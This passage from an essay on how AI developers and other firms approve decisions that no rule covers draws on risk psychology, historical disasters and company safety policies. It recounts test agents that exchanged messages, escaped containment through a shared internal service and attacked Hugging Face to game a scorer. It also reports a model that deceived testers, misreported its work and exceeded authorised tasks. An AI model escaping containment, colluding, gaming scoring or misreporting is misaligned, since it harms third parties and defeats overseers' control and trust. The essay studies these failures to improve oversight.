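The calculations are better at showing that a claim of safety lacks support than at proving that something is safe. If the laboratory's managers accept one serious failure in a million uses, 3,000 tests without a serious failure cannot show that the model meets this standard. They would need about three million such tests, or another kind of evidence.

By the same reasoning, the laboratory will learn slowly about its main question, because each generation gives it only one trial of letting a model help build its successor. If the first trial succeeds, the laboratory can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above 95 per cent. After five successes in a row, the exact upper limit is still 45 per cent, and even this assumes that the five models were alike and that any hidden flaw would have been detected. Probably nobody at the laboratory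 thinks the failure rate is anywhere near 45 per cent, but their confidence has to come from something other than these trials.

LessWrong's *Black Swans* argues that people who call an event a black swan can still assign it a probability, because any decision that depends on the event amounts to assigning one. Suppose letting the model help would save the laboratory $50 million and a hidden flaw would cost $10 billion. If the managers weigh only average gains and losses, going ahead makes sense only if the chance of the flaw is below 1 in 200. This figure describes their bet and isn't evidence that the bet is good, but an approver can use it to ask the research lead why she thinks the chance is that small. She might point to the 3,000 clean tests and their upper limit of 1 in 1,000, but that limit applies to a single use, and the model may make thousands of changes before its successor is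 finished.

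## Why firms overlook risks where no rule names them

The laboratory's managers can weigh the chance of a hidden flaw only because somebody there thought of it. In older industries, people can find many of the risks in existing rules and checklists. In October 1935, a prototype Boeing bomber crashed on a test flight in Ohio because the crew had not released a lock that holds the tail surfaces still on the ground. Pilots then wrote short checklists for each stage of a flight, so later crews did not have to remember the lock or learn about it from another crash.

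In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients after eight hospitals in different countries introduced a 19-item checklist for operations. It included steps such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. A later study of 101 hospitals in Ontario found hardly any change, perhaps because some staff ticked the items without doing them. A checklist therefore helps only if people act on it, and people facing a decision that no rule covers usually don't have one.

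Where no rule names a risk, people mostly rely on experience. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) quotes the geographer Robert Kates, who studied people on flood plains and found that managers did not worry about losses greater than those from the largest recent flood. He blamed the "inability of individuals to conceptualize floods that have never occurred". The founder of the chatbot company has probably seen chatbots invent facts or insult people, so she will test for that. But she may overlook the risk that a customer will miss her own child's birthday to talk to a simulated parent, because she has never seen it happen.

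### What people miss in a list

A firm can write its own list of dangers, but people tend not to notice what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this in *Fault Trees* using the example of a car that won't start. A fault tree is a diagram of a failure's possible causes, which engineers use to estimate how likely a complex system is to fail.

The researchers asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because the car would not start, and to estimate how many of the delays each cause accounted for. One group saw six named causes (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) plus a category called "all other problems". Two other groups saw only three of the named causes, plus "all other problems". The researchers told everyone that the named causes probably did not cover all possibilities.

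Students who saw the full tree put 7.8 per cent of the delays under "all other problems". One of the shortened trees left out the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Students with the full tree had put 46.8 per cent of the delays under these three causes and "all other problems" combined, so students with the shortened tree should have put about that share, six times as much, under "all other problems". They put only about twice as much there and shifted most of the missing delays onto the causes they could still see. Slovic and colleagues wrote that the students effectively didn't think of the causes left out of the tree.

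A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought starting failures of any kind were less likely than people who saw the full tree did. This finding matters more for approvals, because an incomplete list can make the whole activity look safer.

The researchers also gave the task to professional car mechanics with about 15 years of experience on average, who were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. In a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, although they still did not fully allow for what was missing. Knowledge seems to reduce the effect, but nobody has as much experience with models that help to build their successors as a mechanic has with cars that won't start.

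Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate the likelihood of causes left out of a fault tree. People may fail to think of the missing causes. They may be unsure where a missing cause belongs and, for example, count a broken starter motor as a battery problem. Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. If trust is the reason, the effect could be stronger inside a company, where the list comes from a safety team that is supposed to be thorough.

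All of this comes from questionnaires about cars, and the participants could not consult anyone, whereas a safety committee can take a month and invite critics. Even so, the finding has held up in several studies, and experts in other fields have made related mistakes. Slovic and colleagues note that engineers typically did not calculate the chance that a new dam would fail, although about 1 in 300 failed when the reservoir was first filled.

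Spelling out the missing possibilities helps to some extent. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed that people judge an event more likely when a description breaks it into parts. A committee that reads "the model may cause other problems" will worry less than one that reads "the model may copy itself, attack another company or change its own tests". But people often give the parts probabilities that add up to more than the probability they give the whole, so a long list can exaggerate danger.

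In the 1970s, leaders in recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, told the public about remote risks. According to Slovic and colleagues, they soon regretted it because the debate came to treat hypothetical dangers as real. Managers at an AI company may fear the same reaction and keep their list of risks short.

### When a legal answer ends the review

A company without a list of dangers often still has a lawyer, and managers can mistake legal clearance for a safety review.

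Complying with a rule can also lead a firm to overlook a risk that the rule doesn't cover. When the *Titanic* sailed in 1912, British rules required at least 16 lifeboats on ships of 10,000 tons or more. The rules dated from 1894, when the largest liners were about 13,000 tons. The *Titanic* was about 46,000 tons and carried 20 boats, with room for 1,178 of the roughly 2,200 people on board. The owners could truthfully say that they had exceeded the legal requirement, but meeting it did not require anyone to check whether everybody could get off.

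A lawyer for the chatbot company could check the terms of service, the handling of the daughter's data and the duty to tell users that they are talking to software. The company might pass every check without anyone asking what happens when the daughter wants to stop. Legal advice can also discourage people from looking for dangers, because a cautious lawyer may prefer that nobody writes down what a court could later use. This is poor advice in the long run, since failing to look is often no defence. We do not know how often AI companies substitute legal clearance for a safety review.

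### When tests follow the named risks

A frontier safety policy is a developer's own published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It put others, such as models that undermine safeguards, in a category for further research.

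When a company names a few dangers, its staff can build good tests for them, and executives cannot easily drop a test that the company has promised in public. But nobody is assigned to measure the problems it does not name. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that the update had scored well on tests and that users in a trial had liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured flattery, and the company went ahead.

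This matters to the chatbot company because it rents its model, and the model's maker may have tested thoroughly whether it gives help with nerve agents but never tested how it affects someone who is grieving. Flattery is also one of the more likely ways a simulated mother could do harm, since she would agree with everything her daughter says.

### When small departures become normal

People sometimes notice a warning sign and get used to it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, and its seven crew members died. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings should have sealed.

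Engineers had designed the joint assuming that hot gas would not damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found damage to one. They analysed it, concluded that the ring still had a sufficient safety margin, and approved further flights. When later flights brought more damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, not with the original design. After several years, damage that would have stopped the programme at the beginning seemed normal to them. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

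Vaughan argued that most managers had followed the rules at each step, which makes the process harder to detect. Earlier accounts had blamed managers for knowingly breaking safety rules to keep to the schedule. She also described what she called structural secrecy, in which information got lost or became milder as it moved between parts of the organisation. The evening before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer argued against launching in such cold weather, but NASA's top managers never heard about it.

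Her account may be too kind to the people involved. One of those engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier that the joint could cost lives, so the damage had not become normal to everyone. Her account may still hold, because a warning from one engineer has little effect when everybody around him has got used to the problem.

The laboratory could drift in a similar way. Its model might change a file without being asked, and a researcher might find the change harmless and reverse it. After the tenth time, the researcher may stop mentioning these changes.

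### Competition and divided responsibility

Competition can lead a firm to shorten a safety review without anyone deciding that the review is unimportant. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers who once had months to examine OpenAI's models now had days. OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient. That may be true, because software can run many tests that people used to do by hand. Both stories relied largely on unnamed sources, and both were about releases. Internal use involves no launch deadline, but also no launch that would prompt someone to stop and check.

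Even when there is enough time, each person may think a danger is someone else's job. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, and 193 people died when it capsized. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep. The boatswain had seen they were open but did not think closing them was part of his job, and the captain assumed they were closed because nobody had told him otherwise. Some of the company's captains had earlier asked for a warning light on the bridge, and managers had refused. Sailing with open doors was a known danger. A danger that falls between teams is even easier to miss when it is new, because no job description mentions it.

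### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own with tools such as a command line. Most of the agents responsible ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a product that was also involved. No law required OpenAI to get anyone else's agreement before running the test.

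There are two detailed accounts, both published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. These three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from free use of its models, but OpenAI could remove confidential information from their text. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They did not examine how OpenAI had run the test or responded to warnings, so only the company's own account covers those points.

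OpenAI had approved a test of how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It calls such testing routine. Staff switched off some safeguards so the results would show what the models could really do, and they ran the agents in an environment with no direct internet access.

The first known sign of trouble came on 20 April, when an agent stored a file on an internal service meant only to supply software packages. In May, during training, agents began leaving notes for one another there, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both behaviours at about that time.

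On 27 June an alarm led responders to the hacking test, where they saw agents using the service to exchange messages. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the service, and responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and let hacking tests resume on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its test until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public. METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages, about 700 of which joined the attack.

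OpenAI's safeguards and decisions imply several assumptions, which the table compares with what happened.

| What OpenAI seems to have assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| An agent without a direct internet connection cannot reach outside systems | Agents got out through a shared internal service |
| Agents in separate tests work alone | They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week |
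| The tasks can be solved in the intended way | No model ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these |
| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning matters most when staff use models for coding | Research tests had little of this monitoring when the attack began |
| The repairs of 5 and 6 July closed the way out | Agents found another within two days |

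OpenAI had considered part of the danger. It writes that its controls were supposed to prevent uncontrolled network activity and access to forbidden destinations. But it did not expect agents in separate tests to cooperate, and nothing in its report indicates that anyone had asked beforehand whether a test could end in an attack on another company.

### Which explanations fit

The incident most directly supports the explanation about divided responsibility. One team had seen the messages and the internet access in May, and responders saw the messages again in June. But OpenAI writes that during the repairs in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The company now plans to specify which teams must take part in a response and who may stop an activity, which suggests that neither was clear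 enough before.

The explanation about named risks also has good support. Hacking ability was on OpenAI's list of tracked dangers, and the test was meant to measure it. Naming that danger seems to have drawn OpenAI's attention to what a customer might do with the model and away from what the model might do while staff tested it. OpenAI had built its strongest protections for the versions customers use. In later trials, the instructions and software in those versions cut the agents' tendency to attack OpenAI's infrastructure more than a hundredfold, but the agents in the test had neither. OpenAI also says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company designed that monitoring after it knew what to look for.

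The evidence on lists is less direct, because nobody has shown that staff relied on a checklist that omitted the message board. But the findings resemble those of the fault-tree experiments, in that OpenAI had thought about an agent's own internet connection and much less about routes through other equipment. The company now warns that a path to attack "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately".

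Structural secrecy fits the OpenAI case better than the idea that people got used to the warning signs. Getting used to a sign requires seeing it repeatedly, and different people at OpenAI seem to have seen different signs. The case does resemble *Challenger* in that there were warning signs in May, June and early July and no damage outside the company until the attack. The advice of 27 June also fits Vaughan's account of how people get used to such signs, but OpenAI does not give the reasons for it.

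The incident doesn't show whether competition or legal advice played a part. Hacking tests resumed a day after the repairs, which may reflect haste or confidence in the repairs. OpenAI mentions lawyers when describing its response but not when describing how it set up the test. If managers had asked a lawyer whether they could run the test, the lawyer would probably have said yes, because nobody planned to touch another company's computers.

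### Neglect or novelty

OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. Critics could reply that its components had been public for years, so the company neglected a known risk.

The agents were reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI published an example in 2016, in which a program that was supposed to win a boat race went round in circles hitting the same targets for points. A closer precedent appeared in OpenAI's September 2024 safety report on its o1-preview model. A bug made one hacking task impossible to solve as intended, and the model got the answer by working around the test setup. A 2025 report led by Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation listed collusion among AI agents as a type of risk. The warning by Stix and colleagues about weaker safeguards on internal models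 dates from the same year. Anyone who had searched the published research for ways such a test could go wrong would have found all of these.

This reply benefits from hindsight. In 1975 Fischhoff gave students a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those he told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than students who did not know how the war had ended. Researchers have also published warnings about many things that have not happened, and a company cannot prepare equally for all of them. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, studies such risks professionally, yet she titled her Planned Obsolescence essay about the case *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

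The two reports also differ on how new the behaviour was. OpenAI describes agents that looked for solutions online, which is a familiar kind of cheating. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had obtained the answers. Hundreds of agents divided this work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. If METR is right, the published examples of a single model cheating on a single task gave less warning of this behaviour than they appear to.

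Novelty can therefore excuse some of what OpenAI overlooked before May, but not much of what happened afterwards. From late May, the company could have recognised the risk without reading any research, because its own staff had seen agents exchange messages and get onto the internet. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. On 27 June, 11 days before the agents got back onto the internet, people at OpenAI knew enough to stop the test, but the staff on call advised that they did not have to stop it.

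## Who should approve an uncovered decision and by what default

OpenAI's hacking test was going to continue unless somebody stopped it, so the advice of 27 June left the agents running. Every approval procedure has a default, the outcome that follows when the evidence is unclear or nobody decides. The default can be that work goes ahead unless someone shows that it is dangerous, or that it waits until someone shows that it is safe enough.

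American drug law has used both defaults. Under a 1938 statute, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying to the Food and Drug Administration unless the agency objected. In September 1960 Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety data were inadequate and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. If she had not acted, Merrell could have started selling the drug. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked it to severe malformations in newborn babies. It injured about 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States. Congress changed the law in 1962, and since then companies have had to wait for the agency's approval.

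AI developers can mostly continue their work unless a specific reason arises to stop, a default that drug companies lost. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies with published policies. Eight of the policies include conditions for halting development, and nine include conditions for halting deployment. These conditions normally take effect when tests find a dangerous ability that the company cannot yet control.

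### The precautionary argument

People who want developers to wait usually rely on some form of the precautionary argument, which has four premises:

1. The work could cause severe harm that nobody can undo.
2. Nobody can yet estimate reliably how likely that harm is.
3. Waiting by mistake costs less than going ahead by mistake, because the firm can still do the work later.
4. The firm gains most from the work and can most easily find out whether it is safe.

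They conclude that the firm should wait until it has shown that the work is safe enough. Governments endorsed a weaker version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The declaration addresses when governments may act, but it does not require companies to prove anything.

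The premise about severe harm requires a credible account of how the harm would happen. Stix and colleagues gave one for the laboratory when they described how a scheming model could shape later systems. Imagining a disaster is not enough, because anyone can do that for any project.

The premise about uncertainty fits the laboratory better than the chatbot company, because the laboratory gets only one trial per generation and the company can learn from its first customers.

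The Hugging Face case supports the premise about who can get the evidence. In June, an outsider who wanted to stop OpenAI's test would have needed evidence of the message board, and only OpenAI had it. Most critics dispute the remaining premise, that waiting is the less harmful mistake.

### Delay, rivals and paralysis

Delay can also kill people. In October 1988 activists surrounded the Food and Drug Administration's headquarters because people with AIDS were dying while the agency reviewed drugs that might have helped them. The agency later created a faster route for such drugs. The victims of a delay are harder to notice than the victims of a bad product, because nobody can identify the grieving person a withheld chatbot would have comforted.

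This objection shows that waiting has drawbacks, which a firm can sometimes reduce. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), stricter security after the Hugging Face attack caused significant costs and delays in OpenAI's research. OpenAI prioritized moving its safety and alignment work into the newly secured environments so that the pause would delay that work less.

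Another objection is that waiting achieves nothing if rivals go ahead. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had changed its policy so that it might release a "critical risk" model if another laboratory had already released a similar one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is narrower. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards after rigorously confirming a rival's release, but only if this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

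The objection is stronger for releases than for internal research. Once a rival has released a model that helps people make weapons, withholding a similar one prevents less harm. But a rival's careless research does not make a hidden flaw in the laboratory's own models less harmful. The rival's carelessness only supports the claim that a careful laboratory should stay in front. Every laboratory thinks of itself as the careful one, so if all of them accepted this reasoning, none would wait.

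In December 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards for AI companies. Each company would have to show that its safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a defined threshold of ability, so that more careful companies would not fall behind. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the standards. It said that its own recent pause had hurt its competitive position and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic had meanwhile delayed pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it described as unrelated to any safety incident. Two leading laboratories therefore waited for at least some weeks in 2026 without a binding agreement.

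Cass Sunstein, whose maximin principle Kolt uses, made the most general objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that precaution, applied strictly, forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk of disaster. If the laboratory waits, a worse model may dominate the market, and if the chatbot company waits, a lonely mourner may kill herself. This argument defeats a rule that covers every conceivable harm, but not a rule limited to cases where one option could do severe and permanent damage and the other could not.

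### Letting the harm set the default

A firm can therefore choose the default according to how bad the harm would be and whether anyone could repair it. Jeff Bezos gave Amazon's shareholders a business version of this in his 2015 letter. He compared decisions to doors that open one way or both ways, and wanted managers to take the reversible kind quickly. A firm that also counts harm to other people could use defaults like these:

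| | The firm can stop and repair the harm | Nobody can repair the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harm | Proceed and keep a record | Proceed once someone outside the team agrees |
| Severe harm | Proceed in small steps, with someone able to stop the work | Wait until an approver accepts evidence of safety |

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when a person cannot undo the decision and will know more later. This holds even for someone who only weighs average gains and losses.

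The laboratory's earlier figures, a saving of $50 million against a $10 billion flaw, illustrate this. Suppose that three more months of testing would cost $5 million and catch half of such flaws, in which case the laboratory would drop the plan. If p is the chance of a flaw, the average results in millions of dollars are:

Start now: 50 − 10,000p

Test first: −5 + 50(1 − p/2) − 10,000(p/2) = 45 − 5,025p

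Testing first is better than starting now whenever p is above about 1 in 1,000. It also keeps the plan worthwhile up to a risk of about 1 in 110, compared with 1 in 200 for starting now. Managers who put the chance at 1 in 150 should therefore refuse to start today but agree to start after the tests. If the tests could not catch any flaws, the delay would waste $5 million, so a firm that waits needs a plan for learning something in the meantime.

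OpenAI's 2025 framework changes its default in a similar way. For a "High" level of dangerous ability, the company must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. For a "Critical" level, defined as a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent", it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A danger gets this treatment only if it meets five criteria. One is that the harm would be immediate or beyond remedy, which fits the reasoning above. Another, that OpenAI can measure the ability, fits that reasoning badly because it leaves the dangers that are hardest to estimate in a research category with lighter duties. OpenAI could answer that nobody can set a threshold for something they cannot measure.

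A firm that uses such a scheme also has to decide who classifies each case. The person who proposes the work has a reason to call the harm repairable, even when repairing it would mean starting over.

### How biologists paused their own research

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. No law forbade the experiment, but Berg put it off after Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned him to object.

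By 1974 many laboratories could combine DNA from different organisms. In July, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The group could not enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

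About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume the experiments. With no data on the danger, they sorted the experiments into four levels of estimated risk and matched each with a level of containment. Ordinary careful laboratory practice would be enough for work with bacteria that already exchange genes in nature. The most dangerous permitted work would need airlocks, low air pressure to keep microbes in, and showers. The participants also wanted biological barriers, such as strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, to limit the harm from a technician's mistake. They ruled out a few experiments, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

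In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the laboratories it funded. The default had shifted from waiting to proceeding under conditions, and the NIH relaxed those conditions over the following years as experiments continued without harm.

Nearly everyone with a say at Asilomar wanted the research to resume, and the organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. When Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for such work in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, instead appointed a board of residents, including a structural engineer and the owner of a heating oil business. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the research go ahead with some extra safeguards. Laypeople could evidently judge a technical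 case when experts from both sides had to explain it to them.

OpenAI did something similar internally in August 2026. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. It had also paused frontier model use in its research systems wherever the model could run code or reach the internet, then assessed each workload before letting it restart. Help Net Security reports that the strictest controls applied to its most capable model, Astra, and to other work related to hacking. But the company alone estimated the risks and judged the containment. In 1975 scientists from competing laboratories argued about both in front of reporters. They could also check published papers to see whether others were following the rules, whereas AI laboratories publish little about their most valuable work.

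### Getting a case in front of an approver

A committee can only refuse a plan that someone submits to it. In 2012 Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds for a week, to test whether other people's moods would affect theirs. Two Cornell University researchers worked on the study, but Cornell's ethics board concluded that it did not need to review the study because Facebook alone had run the experiment, and the law did not require Facebook to have an ethics board of its own.

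Companies can also skip reviews that their rules require. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve powerful models before either company used them with the public. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. When the *New York Times* reported this in 2024, Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then conceded that some results had come from an early version and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. According to Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), OpenAI's independent directors learned of the lapse when an employee told one of them after a six-hour board meeting in which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it.

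Companies differ in their triggers, the rules that send a case to review. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a full assessment when a model was roughly four times more capable, in equivalent computing power, than the last one assessed, or after six months of further training and similar improvements. These triggers would miss the laboratory's plan if the model had already passed its assessment and only its use had changed. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers every frontier model meant for release, internal agents that substantially advance what AI can do, and significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model. Its Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases. OpenAI's list suits uncovered decisions better, although someone still has to notice that a change is significant.

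A firm of any size could ask these questions about each new plan:

1. Can the system do something that no system the firm has reviewed could do?
2. Will it get access to data, tools, money or other systems that it did not have before?
3. Will it reach people the firm has not tested it with, or people who are unusually vulnerable?
4. Could it cause harm that the firm could not repair?
5. Is there no law, standard or earlier decision that settles whether the firm may do this?

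A yes to one question would send the plan to someone outside the team, but a yes to the fourth question, or to several of the others, would send it to the full committee. Without grading like this, the committee would have to review every plan, and the quality of its reviews would soon fall.

The questions work best when staff cannot avoid them. A laboratory could put them on the form for granting a model new permissions, so that nobody has to remember the review. Even then, staff can answer wrongly out of habit. OpenAI's hacking test used an unreleased model with safeguards disabled, so the answer to at least one question should have been yes, but the company regarded such testing as routine.

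Approvals also go out of date. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI records why it accepts a risk and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate those reasons. If such a condition arises, the case can go back to review without anyone having to argue that the original decision was wrong.

### Who can refuse at four large developers

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence and recommends a decision. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decision for the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, which, in the framework's words, has no ability to "filibuster". The group can delay or embarrass the chief executive but cannot veto a decision.

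The board is a stronger check because it may reverse a decision. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions when they allowed OpenAI to restructure, including a requirement that directors consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions. The profits from a launch should therefore not influence the directors' decision, provided they hear about the problem in time.

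OpenAI has since added two safety reviews. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, requires one before a model moves from research in closed-off environments to internal deployment, and another before it moves from there to outside users. This closes part of the gap around internal use. But the company says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so the group may not see every case.

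Other changes make it harder to tell who decides now. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its 2025 framework. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an automated summary of press reports, states that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had assessed catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, describes OpenAI's later guidelines for justifying new training runs, which include written dissents and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If all three must approve, the head of safety has a veto that the advisory group never had. Mowshowitz would add the board and ordinary technical staff, so that the power to refuse isn't limited to one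 level of management.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both had to approve the release of a model that might have crossed a danger threshold, so either could in effect block it. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, became the officer in 2024. The two then had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake in Anthropic that can choose a majority of the directors. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so these roles may have changed.

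Google DeepMind uses internal councils led by senior company figures. Under its framework, the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council may review a response when a model nears a danger threshold. A model that reaches the threshold can go on general release only after such a body approves a safety case. The framework's update (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes explicitly determining whether a risk is acceptable. It also extends safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research, which is close to what the laboratory plans.

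At Microsoft, staff send a recommendation to the executives responsible for AI governance or their delegates, who make the final decision. Under the company's 2025 framework, staff must argue in the recommendation that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the company can deploy the model securely.

| Company | Who reviews | Who can refuse | Who appoints the reviewers | Who can overrule a decision |
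|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025 framework) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | Company leadership | Board |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Either of them, in effect | The company | Board, through its general power over management |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | The council that reviews the case | Apparently company management | Apparently Google's top management |
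| Microsoft (2025 framework) | Staff who prepare the recommendation | Responsible executives or their delegates | The company | Chief executive and board, through their general powers |

No outsider can block a decision at any of the four companies. Each relies on its executives to refuse work that the company wants to do, or on its directors to find out in time to reverse it. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from developing ChatGPT further until a third party had approved its guardrails.

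### The model OpenAI did not release

Company reviewers sometimes refuse to approve a release. Rai (2026) reported on 29 September, in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, that the company had dropped the model's planned October launch. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done and, without asking, went beyond the tasks testers had authorised.

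Jain said only that the model fell short of the company's standard, not that it would hurt anyone. For this release, OpenAI defaulted to waiting. But this was a fairly easy case, because the predecessor had been out for less than a month, and an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a risk. Altman said on CNBC that it would not have been good for users. We can infer less from this decision about what OpenAI would do with a model that customers would love but that might be dangerous.

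According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. It intends to look for the cause of the problems and apply reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour.

### The chatbot company

The chatbot company has no head of safety and no board committee, and its founder proposes, approves and profits from every plan. She would answer yes to most of the questions above. The company already rented the model, but using a dead woman's messages and selling to mourners are new. A suicide would be irreversible, and no rule settles who may consent for the mother. Microsoft would probably also send such a product to a separate review for sensitive uses, because a risk of psychological injury triggers that review.

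The founder should not be the only person who can say no. One option is a research ethics committee, which universities and hospitals use to review studies on people. Under the main US federal rules, such a committee needs at least five members, including someone who isn't a scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. The institution's officials cannot approve a study the committee has rejected, so the committee has more power than OpenAI's advisory group.

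The rules mostly cover research that the US government funds, so the chatbot company would have to volunteer for review. It could ask a university psychologist to run its trial as a study, or pay one of the independent committees that review research. The committee would look at how the company recruits mourners, what it tells them, who checks on them and how they can leave.

The committee would help less with the mother, because these rules define a "human subject" as a living person. The rules also tell committees not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, so the committee would not weigh what happens if half the mourners in a country eventually talk to simulated parents. It would be an even worse judge of the laboratory's plan, because nearly all the danger there is long-range.

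For the mother, the company can borrow from *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024). The paper recommends that both the person whose data the company uses and the person who will talk to the chatbot should consent, that only adults should have access, and that companies should have a respectful way of retiring a chatbot. Read strictly, this means the company has to turn the daughter away, since her mother never agreed. A looser rule would accept evidence of what the mother would have wanted, but then the company would be judging that evidence while hoping to make a sale. I expect an outside reviewer would insist on the strict rule, at least at first.

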